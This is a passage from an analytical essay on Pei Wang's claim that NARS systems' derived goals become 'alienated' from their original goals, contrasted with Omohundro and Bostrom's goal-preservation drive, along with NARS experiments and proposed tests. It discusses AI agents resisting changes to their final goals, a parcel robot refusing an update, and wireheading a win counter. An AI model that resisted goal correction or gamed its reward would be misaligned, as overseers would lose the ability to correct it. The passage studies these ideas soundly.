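Wang's earlier work leaves room for a compromise. In his doctoral dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, Wang (1995) sorts reasoning systems into three groups. He considers purely axiomatic systems "not intelligent at all" and non-axiomatic ones intelligent. Semi-axiomatic systems, which treat knowledge and resources as insufficient only in some respects, are "intelligent in certain respects". A machine with a fixed goal and revisable beliefs would presumably be semi-axiomatic. If so, it would lose some of its intelligence in Wang's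 sense by having a fixed goal, but not all of it. Whether the loss would matter in practice depends on the job. Wang says in the dissertation that when an intelligent and a non-intelligent method can both solve a problem, the non-intelligent one is usually better because it guarantees a correct solution.

The Oxford paper also left some readers unsure what Wang was recommending. In a 2012 forum discussion of it, *[link] Pei Wang*, one commenter called the paper "mostly wrong" and asked whether Wang considered logically inconsistent subgoals unavoidable or actually desirable. His writings support both readings. To defend the first, he has to show that no bounded system can avoid such inconsistency, and to defend the second, that its benefits outweigh its harm. His examples from art and science are relevant to the second, although they leave out the human motives that turned out badly.

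### What Wang concedes

Wang acknowledges that alienation has many undesired consequences and poses a "great challenge" for anyone trying to make an AI system behave as its designer expects. He also regards intelligence as morally neutral, because a system has no general way to restrict the content of the original goals it receives. In his chapter summary in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, however, he credits alienation with the autonomy, initiative and originality of intelligent systems. In his view the same mechanism produces both the benefits and the harm, so a designer cannot remove the harm without losing some of the benefits.

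Wang also does not conclude that people are bound to lose control of AI. Even an alienated goal comes from an earlier goal and a belief the system held at the time. Restricting the original goals affects only part of this process, but people can also influence the experience that the beliefs come from, which is why Wang emphasizes education so much.

This reply shows that alienated goals have causes, but not that anyone can use those causes to steer the system. A teacher would need to know which beliefs a given experience will produce and which goals the system will later derive from them, and Wang's own claim that new goals do not reduce to old ones makes this hard to predict. The Oxford paper's more cautious conclusion is that nobody has proved any of the challenges unsolvable, which is true but far from being a method for solving them.

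### From leftover questions to leftover goals

The idea is much older than Wang's dispute with the Friendly AI programme. In 1995, when NARS had judgments and questions but not yet goals, Wang described a case in which the system derives two smaller questions from a larger one, and the answer to one of them settles the larger question. The priorities of both the larger question and the smaller one that was answered would then fall quickly, but the other smaller question could keep its priority, and the system might still be working on it after deleting the question it came from.

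Wang admitted that this would be pointless if the system existed only to answer its users' questions. But he argued that because its purpose was to adapt, the leftover question had "value for its own sake". He also wrote that a tutor could educate the system but not completely control it, which he considered not necessarily good or bad. The stakes were low, since a leftover question uses processing time, whereas a leftover goal can make a robot act.

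By 2006 Wang had extended the idea to goals and adopted Allport's term. He used "alienated" only for the extreme case, in which derived tasks become so strong that they prevent the system from fulfilling its input tasks. He wrote that alienation and unpredictability sometimes put the system "out of control" but also make it creative, because it pursues goals nobody assigned, using methods nobody gave it. He thought NARS was too flexible for any "foolproof safety device", yet considered AI no more dangerous than other technologies. His suggestion that NARS might one day play games or enjoy art was a forecast, because the version that would reason about actions was still under development.

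The 2012 paper added the four properties and turned a description of NARS into an argument about AI safety. Wang's later work has kept the same position. In 2021, Wang, Hahm and Xu still described derived goals as a source of independent motivation. Wang still includes the 2012 paper in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, an annotated list on his website, and summarises it by the same four properties. He also lists *Safe baby AGI*, a 2015 paper he wrote with Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson, and gives its message as "Education is the most important way to make AGI safe".

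The second edition of Wang's book on the system's logic, *Non-axiomatic Logic* (2025), turns the 2013 lecture notes into a textbook and, according to the publisher, keeps their original structure. Neither the publisher's description nor Wang's own list suggests that he has withdrawn the argument. Over thirty years he has widened its scope and said more about education as a remedy, but he still holds that what a system derives can become independent of what it was given.

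## The case that an advanced AI would keep its final goals

Wang took the phrase "knowably stable in its goals" from Yudkowsky's (2006) book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought Friendly AI impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own source code and break any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's goals does not give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would have a reason to refuse a rewrite that it knew would make it indifferent to them.

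The pill example covers only changes that the agent recognises. An AI might also rewrite itself to run faster and alter its goals by accident. Yudkowsky pointed to the way engineers check computer chips. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so they prove beforehand that the design is correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps of the proof, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple checker verifies every line. People make mistakes in long proofs, and the program alone would have too many possible steps to search, but together they can produce a proof of ten billion steps that is as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI might combine both abilities, inventing large improvements to its code and proving that each leaves its goals unchanged.

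Wang treats this as an assumption on which the Friendly AI programme rests. Yudkowsky put it more tentatively, as "one way" an AI might remain stable, and did not work out the details. He was more confident that nobody should call the problem unsolvable without studying it closely, because that claim covers every possible design for a mind and a single working example would refute it.

The word "knowably" means that Friendly AI would require a design whose stability people could establish in advance. It would not be enough for some AIs to keep their goals by luck. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, which is a theorem of computer science, but engineers avoid this difficulty by choosing designs they understand. A civil engineer, for example, can establish that a particular bridge will carry 30 tons without being able to assess every possible structure.

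Friendly AI needs this because small risks add up over many rewrites. Suppose each rewrite had one chance in a thousand of altering the AI's goals, independently of the others. The goals would have about a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of surviving a thousand rewrites, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's list of easy ways to wipe out the human species includes building a self-modifying system that works by chance and has no "invariant optimization target".

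### Why an agent would protect its goals

Yudkowsky hoped that careful designers could build an AI that kept its goals. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that nearly every advanced AI would try to keep its goals anyway. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he calls this a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings that Wang co-edited. In a ten-minute talk at that conference, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applies the conclusion to all the systems discussed there, whether they used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

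Omohundro argues that a system that improves itself by finding a better algorithm benefits for the rest of its existence. If it subtly changes its goals by mistake, it will behave badly for just as long, judged by the goals it has now. For example, an agent that loves books would want to make sure that no mutation or malicious suggestion turned it into one that burns them. A system therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything and to work out exactly what its goals are, since its makers may have buried them in complicated code.

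Omohundro expects the clarified goals to take the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources and get nothing in return unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, using up time and energy without being better off. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on the inconsistencies that somebody is already exploiting, but Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would look for all its inconsistencies unless the search took too many resources.

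In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument with fewer assumptions. He doubts that an agent has a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, because it loses little by keeping a few if nobody offers it bets that exploit them. His case for goal preservation requires only that the agent have final goals about the future. The agent is more likely to act on those goals later if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He calls this "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

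The reasoning depends on which goals the agent uses to compare its possible futures. Write $U$ for the value that its present final goals give to a future, and $V$ for the value that some other goals would give. The agent compares

$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] \quad \text{with} \quad E[U \mid \text{switch to } V],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. Suppose a robot's only final goal is to deliver parcels, and it expects to deliver 1,000 over its working life. An update would make it care about patrolling instead, after which it would deliver only 200. The robot compares 1,000 with 200 and has reason to refuse. The extra patrols count for nothing, because the robot does not value patrols when it makes the decision.

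An agent with a reason to keep its goal may have a stronger reason to risk losing it. Suppose another update would double the robot's deliveries to 2,000 but has a 1% chance of replacing its goal with patrolling. The expected number of deliveries is then 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 200 = 1,982, so a robot that cares only about deliveries should install it. It should keep accepting updates with this risk as long as each one improves deliveries by more than about 1%. After a hundred of them, the chance that the delivery goal has survived is only 37%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Yudkowsky wanted proofs as well as motives, since an agent that values its present goals can still knowingly take risks that are likely to replace them over time.

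Omohundro presented the tendency largely as a warning, because an AI would protect a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter can keep that goal without ever playing chess, by raising the number directly. Friendly AI therefore needs both the right goal and a way to keep it, because preserving a wrong goal would make the mistake harder to correct.

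### What the agent has to be able to do

The argument works only if the agent can represent its final goals, foresee changes to them, and prevent those changes. Bostrom focuses on superintelligent agents, which far exceed people in this kind of reasoning, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it achieve its goals.

To protect a final goal, an agent must distinguish it from the means of achieving it. Muehlhauser and Helm assume that an advanced AI has a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, which builds in this distinction. Omohundro expects systems without a utility function to develop one. Bostrom observes that people, by contrast, often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that many of them do not know precisely what those goals are. It is also debatable whether NARS has anything that could serve as a protected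 final goal.

An agent can easily foresee a change to its final goals if the change comes from a single decision, as with the murder pill, but it is much harder if the change builds up in small steps, as it did for the chemist who came to love the work. No single day's work looks like a choice between two sets of final goals, so an agent would have to monitor itself continually to notice the change.

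An agent may foresee a change in its final goals and still welcome it. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child and expect to love the child for its own sake, although they do not particularly value that future child yet and may not even like children. He suggests that they may already want to become people who care in this way, or may want the experience of parenthood, which includes coming to care. In both cases, their present goals guide a decision that gives them a new final goal.

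An agent also needs enough power to prevent a change to its goals. Omohundro imagines a system so capable that it treats any barrier its makers put in its way as another problem to solve. A weaker system might know that its owner planned to replace its goals the next day and be unable to stop this. The argument therefore gives more support to the prediction that an agent will try to keep its goals than to the prediction that it will succeed.

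### When an agent would change its own goals

Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. In one, others can see what its goals are. Potential partners may refuse a deal because they do not trust the agent to keep its side, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another example, in which an agent comes to value retaliation even when retaliating harms it, and reveals this to deter attackers.

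Other agents may also care what goals an AI has, which gives it a reason to change them to please or frustrate those agents. Or the AI may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro gives an extreme example, a utility function that rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the agent does best by overwriting that function.

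The remaining exception is the cost of storing and processing goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent may discard part of its utility function if keeping that part costs a lot compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. What the agent stands to lose must matter too, so a fuller version of the condition would be

$$c > p \times v,$$

where $c$ is the cost of keeping that part, $p$ is the chance that the agent will need it, and $v$ is what the agent would then lose by not having it. A delivery robot might have a long list of preferences about handling live animals and expect never to carry any. Deleting the list would free memory at almost no expected cost to its present goals. But if the robot underestimated $p$, it could delete a rule that its designers had included for a rare emergency.

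This comes close to Wang's concern about limited resources, but Bostrom's agent weighs the loss before deciding to delete something. NARS removes an item because its priority has fallen below that of its competitors, without comparing the loss with the system's original goals. Wang is also concerned about processing time, which is a larger problem than storage. A robot needs very little memory to store the goal "deliver parcels", but it may not have time to check whether thousands of derived goals still serve it.

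Defenders of stable goals tend to treat the resource problem as marginal. Omohundro called the storage exception "probably not so likely". In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, excludes the hardest cases from the start. These are goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. A wide range of goals lies between these and goals that take almost no resources to consult. An agent with goals in that range could function well but would usually have to act without checking them in full. Wang thinks every intelligent system is in this position.

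### The dialogue of April 2012

The dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang ran from 7 to 20 April 2012. Muehlhauser began by listing statements that he and Ben Goertzel agreed on, including that AGI was likely this century and might threaten humanity's existence. Wang had told him privately that he agreed too, depending on what "AGI" meant, so Muehlhauser asked for his definition. He also asked whether researchers should speed up safety work and slow down capabilities work, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

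Wang answered on 8 April that he meant computer systems that follow roughly the same principles as the human mind. He rejected the proposal to slow down, partly because he believed that the kind of AGI Muehlhauser had in mind "will never be built". Muehlhauser replied the same day that his own definition was broader, but that Wang's would give the same result. He expected a wide range of agents about as adaptable as humans to develop similar instrumental goals, even with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he referred Wang to Bostrom's paper. He conceded that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now", but thought it might be the only way to secure a desirable future.

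On 10 April Wang objected that a broad notion can cover systems with too little in common to support any useful conclusion. His example was AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser with unlimited computing power. NARS does not approximate AIXI, so a conclusion about AIXI may not apply to NARS, and by Wang's definition AIXI is not intelligent. He could not get Bostrom's paper but guessed that it relied on additional assumptions. He also raised two difficulties that would remain even if goals never changed. First, people seldom agree on what they want, so he wondered where the specification of a friendly AI's goals would come from. Second, an AI with exactly the right goals could still do damage in a new situation out of ignorance.

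Muehlhauser replied that his definition covered both systems like AIXI and systems with limited resources, because both could use what they had efficiently to achieve goals. He then asked whether Wang really thought that nobody would ever build a machine better than people at achieving goals in nearly every field, and if so, whether humans were close to a natural limit. In his next message, on 12 April, Wang summarised his position without answering directly. The question deserved an answer, because such a machine would be no less dangerous if it weren't intelligent in Wang's sense. But even if the machine is possible, it doesn't follow that it would keep its goals, which was the point Wang returned to in his summary.

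On 19 April Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI would be adaptive, in the sense that its instrumental goals would change with experience. But he quoted Bostrom's argument and maintained that advanced AGIs would have reason to preserve their final goals. Muehlhauser and Wang could both accept that a robot changes only its means when it finds one charging dock always occupied and starts using another. Muehlhauser did not concede Wang's further claim that a means can become an end in itself. If the robot comes to pursue charging for its own sake, it has a new final goal, although nobody has edited the old one and the robot has never decided to replace it.

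Muehlhauser also agreed that nobody could predict an AGI's exact behaviour from its final goals alone, because its behaviour also depends on its knowledge and resources. He thought people could still predict what the behaviour would achieve. His example was a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to finish *Super Mario Bros* in half an hour. People can be fairly sure it will succeed without knowing which moves it will make, and the more knowledge and resources it has, the more confident they can be. Yudkowsky had used a similar example, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city can predict that a local friend driving to the airport will get there, but not which turns the friend will take.

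These examples work well for a system with one known goal that lasts until it has finished. Since they start from a lasting goal, they are not evidence that an AI's goals will last. Bostrom states this condition when he says that people can predict an AI's behavior from its designers' intentions if the designers have succeeded in making it stably pursue the goal they set. The visitor would be less sure of reaching the airport if the friend had three errands to run on the way and kept thinking of more, which is closer to how Wang describes an intelligent system.

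Muehlhauser did not find the predictability reassuring. Nobody knew how to specify what people want, so he expected a machine that reliably achieved its final goals to cause many unintended consequences. He also gave Wang a list of open safety problems and thought researchers could study most of them before anyone knew how to build an AGI.

Wang ended the exchange the next day without agreement. He wrote that both sides had made their beliefs clear, that trying to convince each other would be an inefficient use of time, and that each could analyse the question in later publications. His Oxford paper that December replied to Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom by name. Wang accepted that an AGI would probably develop some common intermediate goals, such as protecting itself, but saw too little reason to think that these would converge regardless of the system's experience. He did not discuss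 the argument that an agent has reason to protect its final goals, although Muehlhauser had quoted it to him.

### Agreement that intelligence is morally neutral

Wang and Bostrom agree that making a system more intelligent does not by itself make it good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on an island or calculate the digits of pi. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. In the dialogue, Wang called intelligence "morally neutral" because designers can implant any initial goals, and because systems with the same design and initial goals can develop very different goals through different experience.

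In his defense of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong suggests that a better term for "intelligence" would be the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources, citing a 2011 paper by Wang. One of his arguments imagines a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years to build an efficient AI with some chosen goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that the society would be bound to fail for some goals, which Armstrong finds extraordinarily hard to believe.

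The agreement covers which goals an intelligent system could have, but not how long it would keep them. Armstrong says he is trying to show only that certain combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not how the two can vary over time. Wang can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject goal preservation. His second reason for calling intelligence morally neutral is that goals change with experience.

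Armstrong agrees with Omohundro on goal preservation, and expects designers and self-improving AIs to do everything they can to keep the AIs' goals from drifting. Yet one of his methods for giving an AI an unusual final goal depends on a process much like Allport's functional autonomy. A simple program would threaten to erase a more capable one unless it worked towards an assigned goal. At first the capable program would pursue that goal only to survive. Armstrong suggests that if it were anything like a human, it would quickly adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to identify with their captors, and the threat would no longer be necessary. Armstrong proposes this as a way to install a goal, but the same process could also give an AI a new goal that competes with one its designers wanted to protect.

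## What NARS programs have been shown to do

Muehlhauser and Wang argued about machines that did not yet exist, but researchers have published experiments with several versions of NARS. In these experiments, NARS derives useful goals, resolves conflicts between goals and gives up actions that stop working. None of the experiments shows a derived goal outlasting its parent goal or overriding it in the way Wang describes.

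### Jumping an obstacle and braking for a pedestrian

Wang and two colleagues at Temple published two small demonstrations in 2021. In the first, an agent starts with a single goal, to touch a finish line, and some background knowledge, including that it can jump to get past obstacles. When an obstacle blocks its way, the agent derives the goal of jumping over it, jumps, and continues towards the line. This is a clear case of derivation, because nobody gave the agent the goal of jumping. But touching the finish line remained its goal throughout and jumping served that goal, so a program with an ordinary goal tree could have done the same.

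The second demonstration is a car that can drive forward and brake. Its users give it two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians, which conflict when a pedestrian stands in the middle of the road. The program then derives evidence for braking and against driving from the pedestrian goal, and together these make it brake. The conflict is between two original goals, so the example supports Wang's claim that goals restrict one another. It does not test whether a derived goal can work against the goal it came from, because braking helped to protect the pedestrian while the pedestrian was there. A test of alienation would have to check whether the car kept braking after the road cleared.

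Each demonstration is a single illustrated scenario, without a count of trials or failures.

### The light and the button

The car's reason not to drive was a goal for the opposite event, "not driving". NARS programmers often write avoidance this way, and in July 2026 Xu showed how it can go wrong.

Suppose a system has a button it can press and a light that is sometimes on. It believes that pressing the button while the light is on leads to hurt, with a frequency of 0.7. It also believes that pressing the button in general leads to no hurt, with a frequency of 0.9. Both beliefs have a confidence of 0.99. The programmer wants the system to avoid hurt and has expressed this as the goal "no hurt". A sensible agent would not press the button when the light was on and would have no need to press it at other times.

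The system may instead press the button in both situations. Pressing usually leads to "no hurt", so the system reasons backwards from the goal "no hurt" and derives pressing as a means to it. When the light comes on, the first belief counts against pressing, but its frequency is lower than that of the second. The ordinary deduction formula gives pressing an expected desirability of about 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for not pressing. Pursuing the goal of avoiding hurt can therefore lead the system to press the button under the light, which hurts it about seven times in ten.

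The belief that pressing usually leads to no hurt is a poor reason to press, even if it is accurate, because the system might have been just as safe doing nothing. Similarly, a delivery robot told to avoid collisions might keep ringing its bell in an empty corridor because it has noticed that collisions seldom follow.

### Two meanings of a negated goal

Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity in the notation. With $D$ again standing for the virtual desired state, someone who negates the goal $G$ could mean either of two things:

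$$(\neg G) \Rightarrow D \qquad \text{or} \qquad G \Rightarrow (\neg D).$$

On the first reading, the absence of $G$ contributes to the desired state, so the system should pursue whatever causes that absence. On the second, $G$ leads to the opposite of the desired state, so the system should avoid whatever causes $G$. The programmer who wrote "no hurt" meant the second, but the inference rules applied the first. The logic could not express the second reading because nobody had defined the negation of $D$.

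Xu therefore defines it and adds a new kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for an event the system should avoid. An anti-goal has an aversion-value, which is the truth-value of "$G$ implies the opposite of $D$". If A leads to C and C is an anti-goal, A also becomes an anti-goal, and the deduction formula gives its strength. The system should therefore avoid pressing the button while the light is on. When the light is off, the system believes that pressing usually leads to no hurt, which gives it almost no reason to press or to refrain, so it does nothing.

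Avoiding some harms requires action, though. For example, a machine that is about to overheat may need to turn on a fan. For these cases, Xu adds an operation called "prevent", which converts the anti-goal "overheating" into the goal "prevent overheating". To conclude that the fan prevents overheating, the system needs evidence that, in hot conditions, the machine stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off.

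### Four tests of the remedy

To check the new rules, Xu wrote a minimal program and ran it in four settings for 160 working cycles each. For the first 80 cycles the program acted at random, which let it learn what happened under the light when it pressed the button and when it didn't. For the last 80, the goal or anti-goal it had derived controlled the button. A separate tally, which the program did not use to derive its goals, added a point when food appeared and subtracted one when hurt occurred.

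| Effect of pressing under the light | Instruction | What the program derived | Behaviour in the last 80 cycles | Tally in the last 80 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings food | Get food | Goal to press | Pressed | Kept rising |
| Brings hurt | Avoid hurt | Anti-goal to press | Did not press | Nearly flat |
| Prevents hurt | Avoid hurt | Goal to press | Pressed | Nearly flat |
| Prevents food | Get food | Anti-goal to press | Did not press | Kept rising |

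The program derived the right motivation in all four settings, and its losses in the two hurt settings came mainly from the random phase. It had to learn more in the two prevention settings. A program cannot directly observe an action that did not happen, so Xu gave it a piece of knowledge that made it form the idea of "light without pressing" and collect evidence about it. People also seem to find such cases harder. In a 2012 experiment that Xu cites, participants learned to act for a reward, or hold back to avoid a punishment, more easily than they learned to act to avoid a punishment or hold back for a reward.

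These tests show that the new rules give sensible answers in simple worlds where pressing has a consistent effect. They do not compare the new rules with the old notation, so they do not measure how often the old notation leads a working NARS program to wrong conclusions.

### Why the paradox is not goal alienation

The paradox has a different cause from alienation, even though pressing the button is a derived goal that defeats its parent. The system still has the goal "no hurt" and derives pressing from it afresh each time, so the link between the two goals is not merely historical. The system could make this mistake on its first day, with accurate beliefs and unlimited memory.

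A better notation removes the paradox but would not affect alienation. Suppose a robot avoids a corridor because it once slipped on the wet floor there, and the owner later lays a carpet. The anti-goal "avoid the corridor" no longer has a purpose, but it could persist for the same reasons as any other derived goal. Xu leaves how a system acquires its motivations to future work. The paradox still matters to designers because many of their safety instructions concern things to avoid.

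### Longer runs and harder problems

Hammer and Lofthouse had OpenNARS and ONA each play the video game Pong for 24 hours. OpenNARS took about two minutes to learn and hit the ball 2.5 times for every miss (a success rate of about 71%), with minor fluctuations during the first three hours. ONA learned in less than ten seconds and hit the ball 156.6 times for every miss (about 99.4%), although its version of the game was harder, with a ball that moved about twice as fast and three operations to choose from instead of two.

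A day of steady play is mild evidence that a NARS program can keep pursuing a goal. But the program has little else to pursue in Pong. The few derived goals that help, such as moving the bat under the ball, remain useful throughout the game, so the game does not create the conditions for them to become alienated.

Other tests involve longer chains of reasoning. In one, the program had to turn a screw without a screwdriver, using what it knew about the objects around it. The solution was to melt a toothbrush and reshape the plastic into a tool. ONA found this consistently within 30 inference steps, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. In another test, ONA watched a user activate two switches, then reached and activated a third by itself. In both tests, the program connected an original goal to actions that nobody had listed for it. Both tests end once the program achieves that goal,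 so they don't show whether derived goals persist afterward.

Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. Each program played each game ten times, for 10,000 iterations each time. Their final scores were nearly equal in Space Invaders (0.86 of shots on target for ONA, 0.85 for Q-learning) and in a simplified Pong (0.98 and 0.97). In a grid world, ONA's simulated robot collected 91 pieces of food and Q-learning's collected 87.

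The only large difference between ONA and Q-learning was in a version of Pong where the bat kept moving until the player stopped it. ONA scored 0.80 and Q-learning 0.61, because ONA learned to use the stop action in seven of its ten runs and the Q-learner never did. ONA succeeded because of the beliefs it had formed. It had much evidence that moving left often fails to hit a ball on the left, but also that moving left brings the bat into line with the ball and that stopping there leads to a hit. This makes "bat in line with the ball" a good intermediate goal, and it stays tied to hitting the ball because ONA keeps getting evidence about both steps as it plays.

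Hammer kept the objective fixed to make the comparison fair, since a Q-learner has to relearn its estimates when its objective changes. He left multiple and changing goals, the conditions under which Wang expects alienation, to later work.

### When an action stops working

*Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) reports the experiments closest to the question. Johansson trained ONA the way psychologists train rats, by rewarding some responses and not others. On each trial, one symbol appeared on the left and one on the right, and the program had to choose a side. The experimenter entered an arbitrary goal, G, to prompt a choice, then reported that G had occurred if the choice was correct and that it had not if the choice was wrong.

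At first the correct choice was the side with symbol A1. ONA was choosing correctly every time after two blocks of twelve trials, and it continued to do so in a test without feedback. Johansson then reversed the rule, so that the side with A2 was correct. ONA was right on 75% of trials in the last of four retraining blocks, and on 91.7% in a final test without feedback.

In one example, the program believed that choosing left when A1 was on the left would lead to G, with the truth-value (0.98; 0.41). One failure supplied contrary evidence of (0.00; 0.19), and combining the two gave (0.74; 0.48). Further failures weakened the belief until the program gave up its old response, returned to random exploration and discovered the new rule.

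This is evidence against a strong reading of Wang's argument, on which a NARS program would keep following a means that no longer served its goal. With prompt and clear feedback, ONA abandoned the old response within a few dozen trials. It learned the reversed rule more slowly than the original one, so it may have kept giving the old response for a while after that response stopped being useful. Random exploration also produces wrong choices and could account for some of the delay.

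The experiment could not have detected a derived goal that survived its parent. Johansson entered the parent goal, G, again on every trial, and the program ran for 100 time steps between trials. If a desire's confidence fell by a tenth at each step, less than 0.01% of it would remain by the next trial. Johansson tracked the program's beliefs about which choices lead to G, but did not record how much desire to make a choice remained after G had gone.

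*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, 2022) compared learners on balancing a pole on a moving cart, changing the task's settings and later restoring them. Only NARS performed about as well after the restoration as it had at the start. It had evidently retained what it learned in the first phase, even though that knowledge had been less useful in between. Retaining such knowledge lets a NARS program quickly resume an old means when circumstances call for it, but this is different from retaining a desire to balance the pole.

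### Robots and practical applications

Reports of practical work contain less about goals. Hammer and Lofthouse say in their guide to the ONA code that the program became the core reasoning component of a system to assist first responders, developed with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that they tried it for traffic surveillance with Cisco. They describe the experiments with autonomous robots as "initial". OpenNARS's *ONA controlling Transbot* (2021), a set of instructions for running ONA on a small robot, is labelled "work-in-progress". Digital Futures' *Scavenger* project in Stockholm is meant to put non-axiomatic reasoning into a mobile robot that collects waste in a city-like environment. A robot like that, working for weeks with several users, would be a much better test for goal alienation than a game of Pong.

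Some large tests involve no goals. The 1,000 problems in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, for example, only require ONA to classify a statement as true, false or uncertain.

No published study appears to have measured how a NARS program's derived goals relate to its original ones over time. The evidence for alienation therefore comes from the programs' design, which gives reason to expect some leftover goals. Nobody has reported how common these leftover goals are, how long they last or how much they interfere with the goals people gave the system.

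### How to measure alienation

Existing software could supply much of the data. ONA can print its derivations as it runs, and a user can save them to a file. Brady's DriftNARS library can notify other software whenever it receives, derives or revises an event. It also reports each decision, with the belief it was based on and the expected desirability of the action.

For each derived goal, a useful log would record the parent goal and belief that produced it, and the desire-value and priority of both goals at regular intervals. It would also record which goal prompted each action. The simulator would have to record separately whether the action helped the parent goal, since the program's beliefs about this may be wrong.

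An experimenter could let the delivery robot work until it had derived "battery charged" many times, then divide the runs into three groups. In the first, the experimenter would delete every errand that required a charged battery and see how long the robot kept returning to the dock. This would show whether the derived goal persisted without its parent goals. In the second, the experimenter would keep the errands but give the robot a permanent power supply, so that charging only delayed its deliveries. This would show whether the derived goal could obstruct a parent goal that was still active. The third group would continue unchanged for comparison.

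A more direct test of the goal's effect would be to make two copies of the robot's program at the same moment and delete "battery charged" from one. If that copy then delivered more parcels than the other, the goal had been reducing deliveries. The program might derive the goal again within a few steps, but the log should then show whether the goal came from a current errand or an old one.

The experimenter would have to avoid re-entering the original goals on every trial and log random actions separately, because a robot that reaches the dock by chance looks the same as one that goes there to charge. All the goals should also describe events to bring about, so that the fault Xu identified does not distort the result.

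ONA discounts old desires, so leftover goals should disappear sooner in ONA than in OpenNARS. According to OpenNARS's *Releases*, version 0.9.1 of ONA also introduced a layered queue that balances resources among goals by how many derivations separate them from the original goal. This could make it harder for many derived goals to crowd out the goals a user supplied. Running the same test on versions before and after the change would show whether it does.

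## Does limited knowledge force the original goal to lose its hold?

Even if an experiment of this kind found dozens of leftover goals in a NARS robot, it would leave open whether the robot had to end up that way. Wang's premises about limited knowledge and resources show that derived goals can drift. His conclusion that no original goal can keep guiding the system also requires that every way of preserving a goal within those limits would fail.

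### Means, ends and origins

Some readers of the 2012 dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang thought Wang's conclusion rested on a confusion. One complained that Wang, unlike Muehlhauser, did not separate instrumental goals from ultimate ones, then noticed Wang's distinction between original and derived goals but doubted that it was the same idea. Another gave the example of someone who starts a doctorate, dislikes it and becomes a surfing teacher. The plan has changed, but research and surfing may both have been means to happiness. If Wang meant only this kind of change, his view would be compatible with a fixed final goal.

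*The self-organization of goals*, a section of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, says that goals differ in originality, priority and durability, and that none of these alone will always make a goal dominant. Originality is a fact about a goal's history and gives the goal no lasting privilege. The surfing teacher would be an example of alienation if they had taken up surfing to be happy and kept doing it after it made them miserable.

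So the readers had found a gap in Wang's argument, though he was not confused. NARS doesn't mark any goal as wanted for its own sake, so it has no rule that keeps a means subordinate to its end. This is specific to NARS's design, and another designer could add the mark and make the system keep means subordinate to the marked goals. Whether this is feasible under AIKR depends on how many resources the enforcement needs and how much it achieves.

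### Entering the original goal again

The easiest method is to give the system its original goals again from time to time, as Hahm and colleagues suggest in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*. A person or a timer could do this. Animals have something similar, since biological drives such as hunger come back periodically, as Wang notes.

Entering the original goal again at regular intervals needs almost no memory, but it takes processing time from other tasks. In an invented example, "parcel delivered" enters with a priority of 0.9 and loses a fifth of its priority in each period. Entering it again every two periods would keep its priority from falling below about 0.58. If fifty other tasks have an average priority of 0.3, and the system selects tasks in proportion to priority, the delivery goal gets between 4% and 6% of the selections. With two hundred other tasks, it gets about 1%.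 A small share may be enough if many of the other tasks are means to the delivery, but the method doesn't ensure that they are.

Re-entry therefore keeps the original goal in the system but doesn't ensure that it guides the system's behavior. It also doesn't remove leftover goals, and may strengthen them. Each time the robot returns to "parcel delivered", it can derive "battery charged" again and raise that goal's priority, even if the battery already has enough charge for the trip.

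### Recording parents and rechecking them

A designer could instead have the system store the parents of every derived goal and check regularly that each goal still serves one of them. If the system has $L$ links between goals and parents, can check $r$ links per second, and spends a share $s$ of its time on checking, a full round takes

$$T = \frac{L}{s\,r}.$$

A robot with 10,000 derived goals and an average of three parents per goal has 30,000 links to check. If it can check 1,000 links per second and spends 5% of its time doing so, a full round takes ten minutes. Spending half its time on checks would cut this to one minute but make the robot much slower at everything else. A leftover goal would survive for at most one round if the robot checked parents before their offspring.

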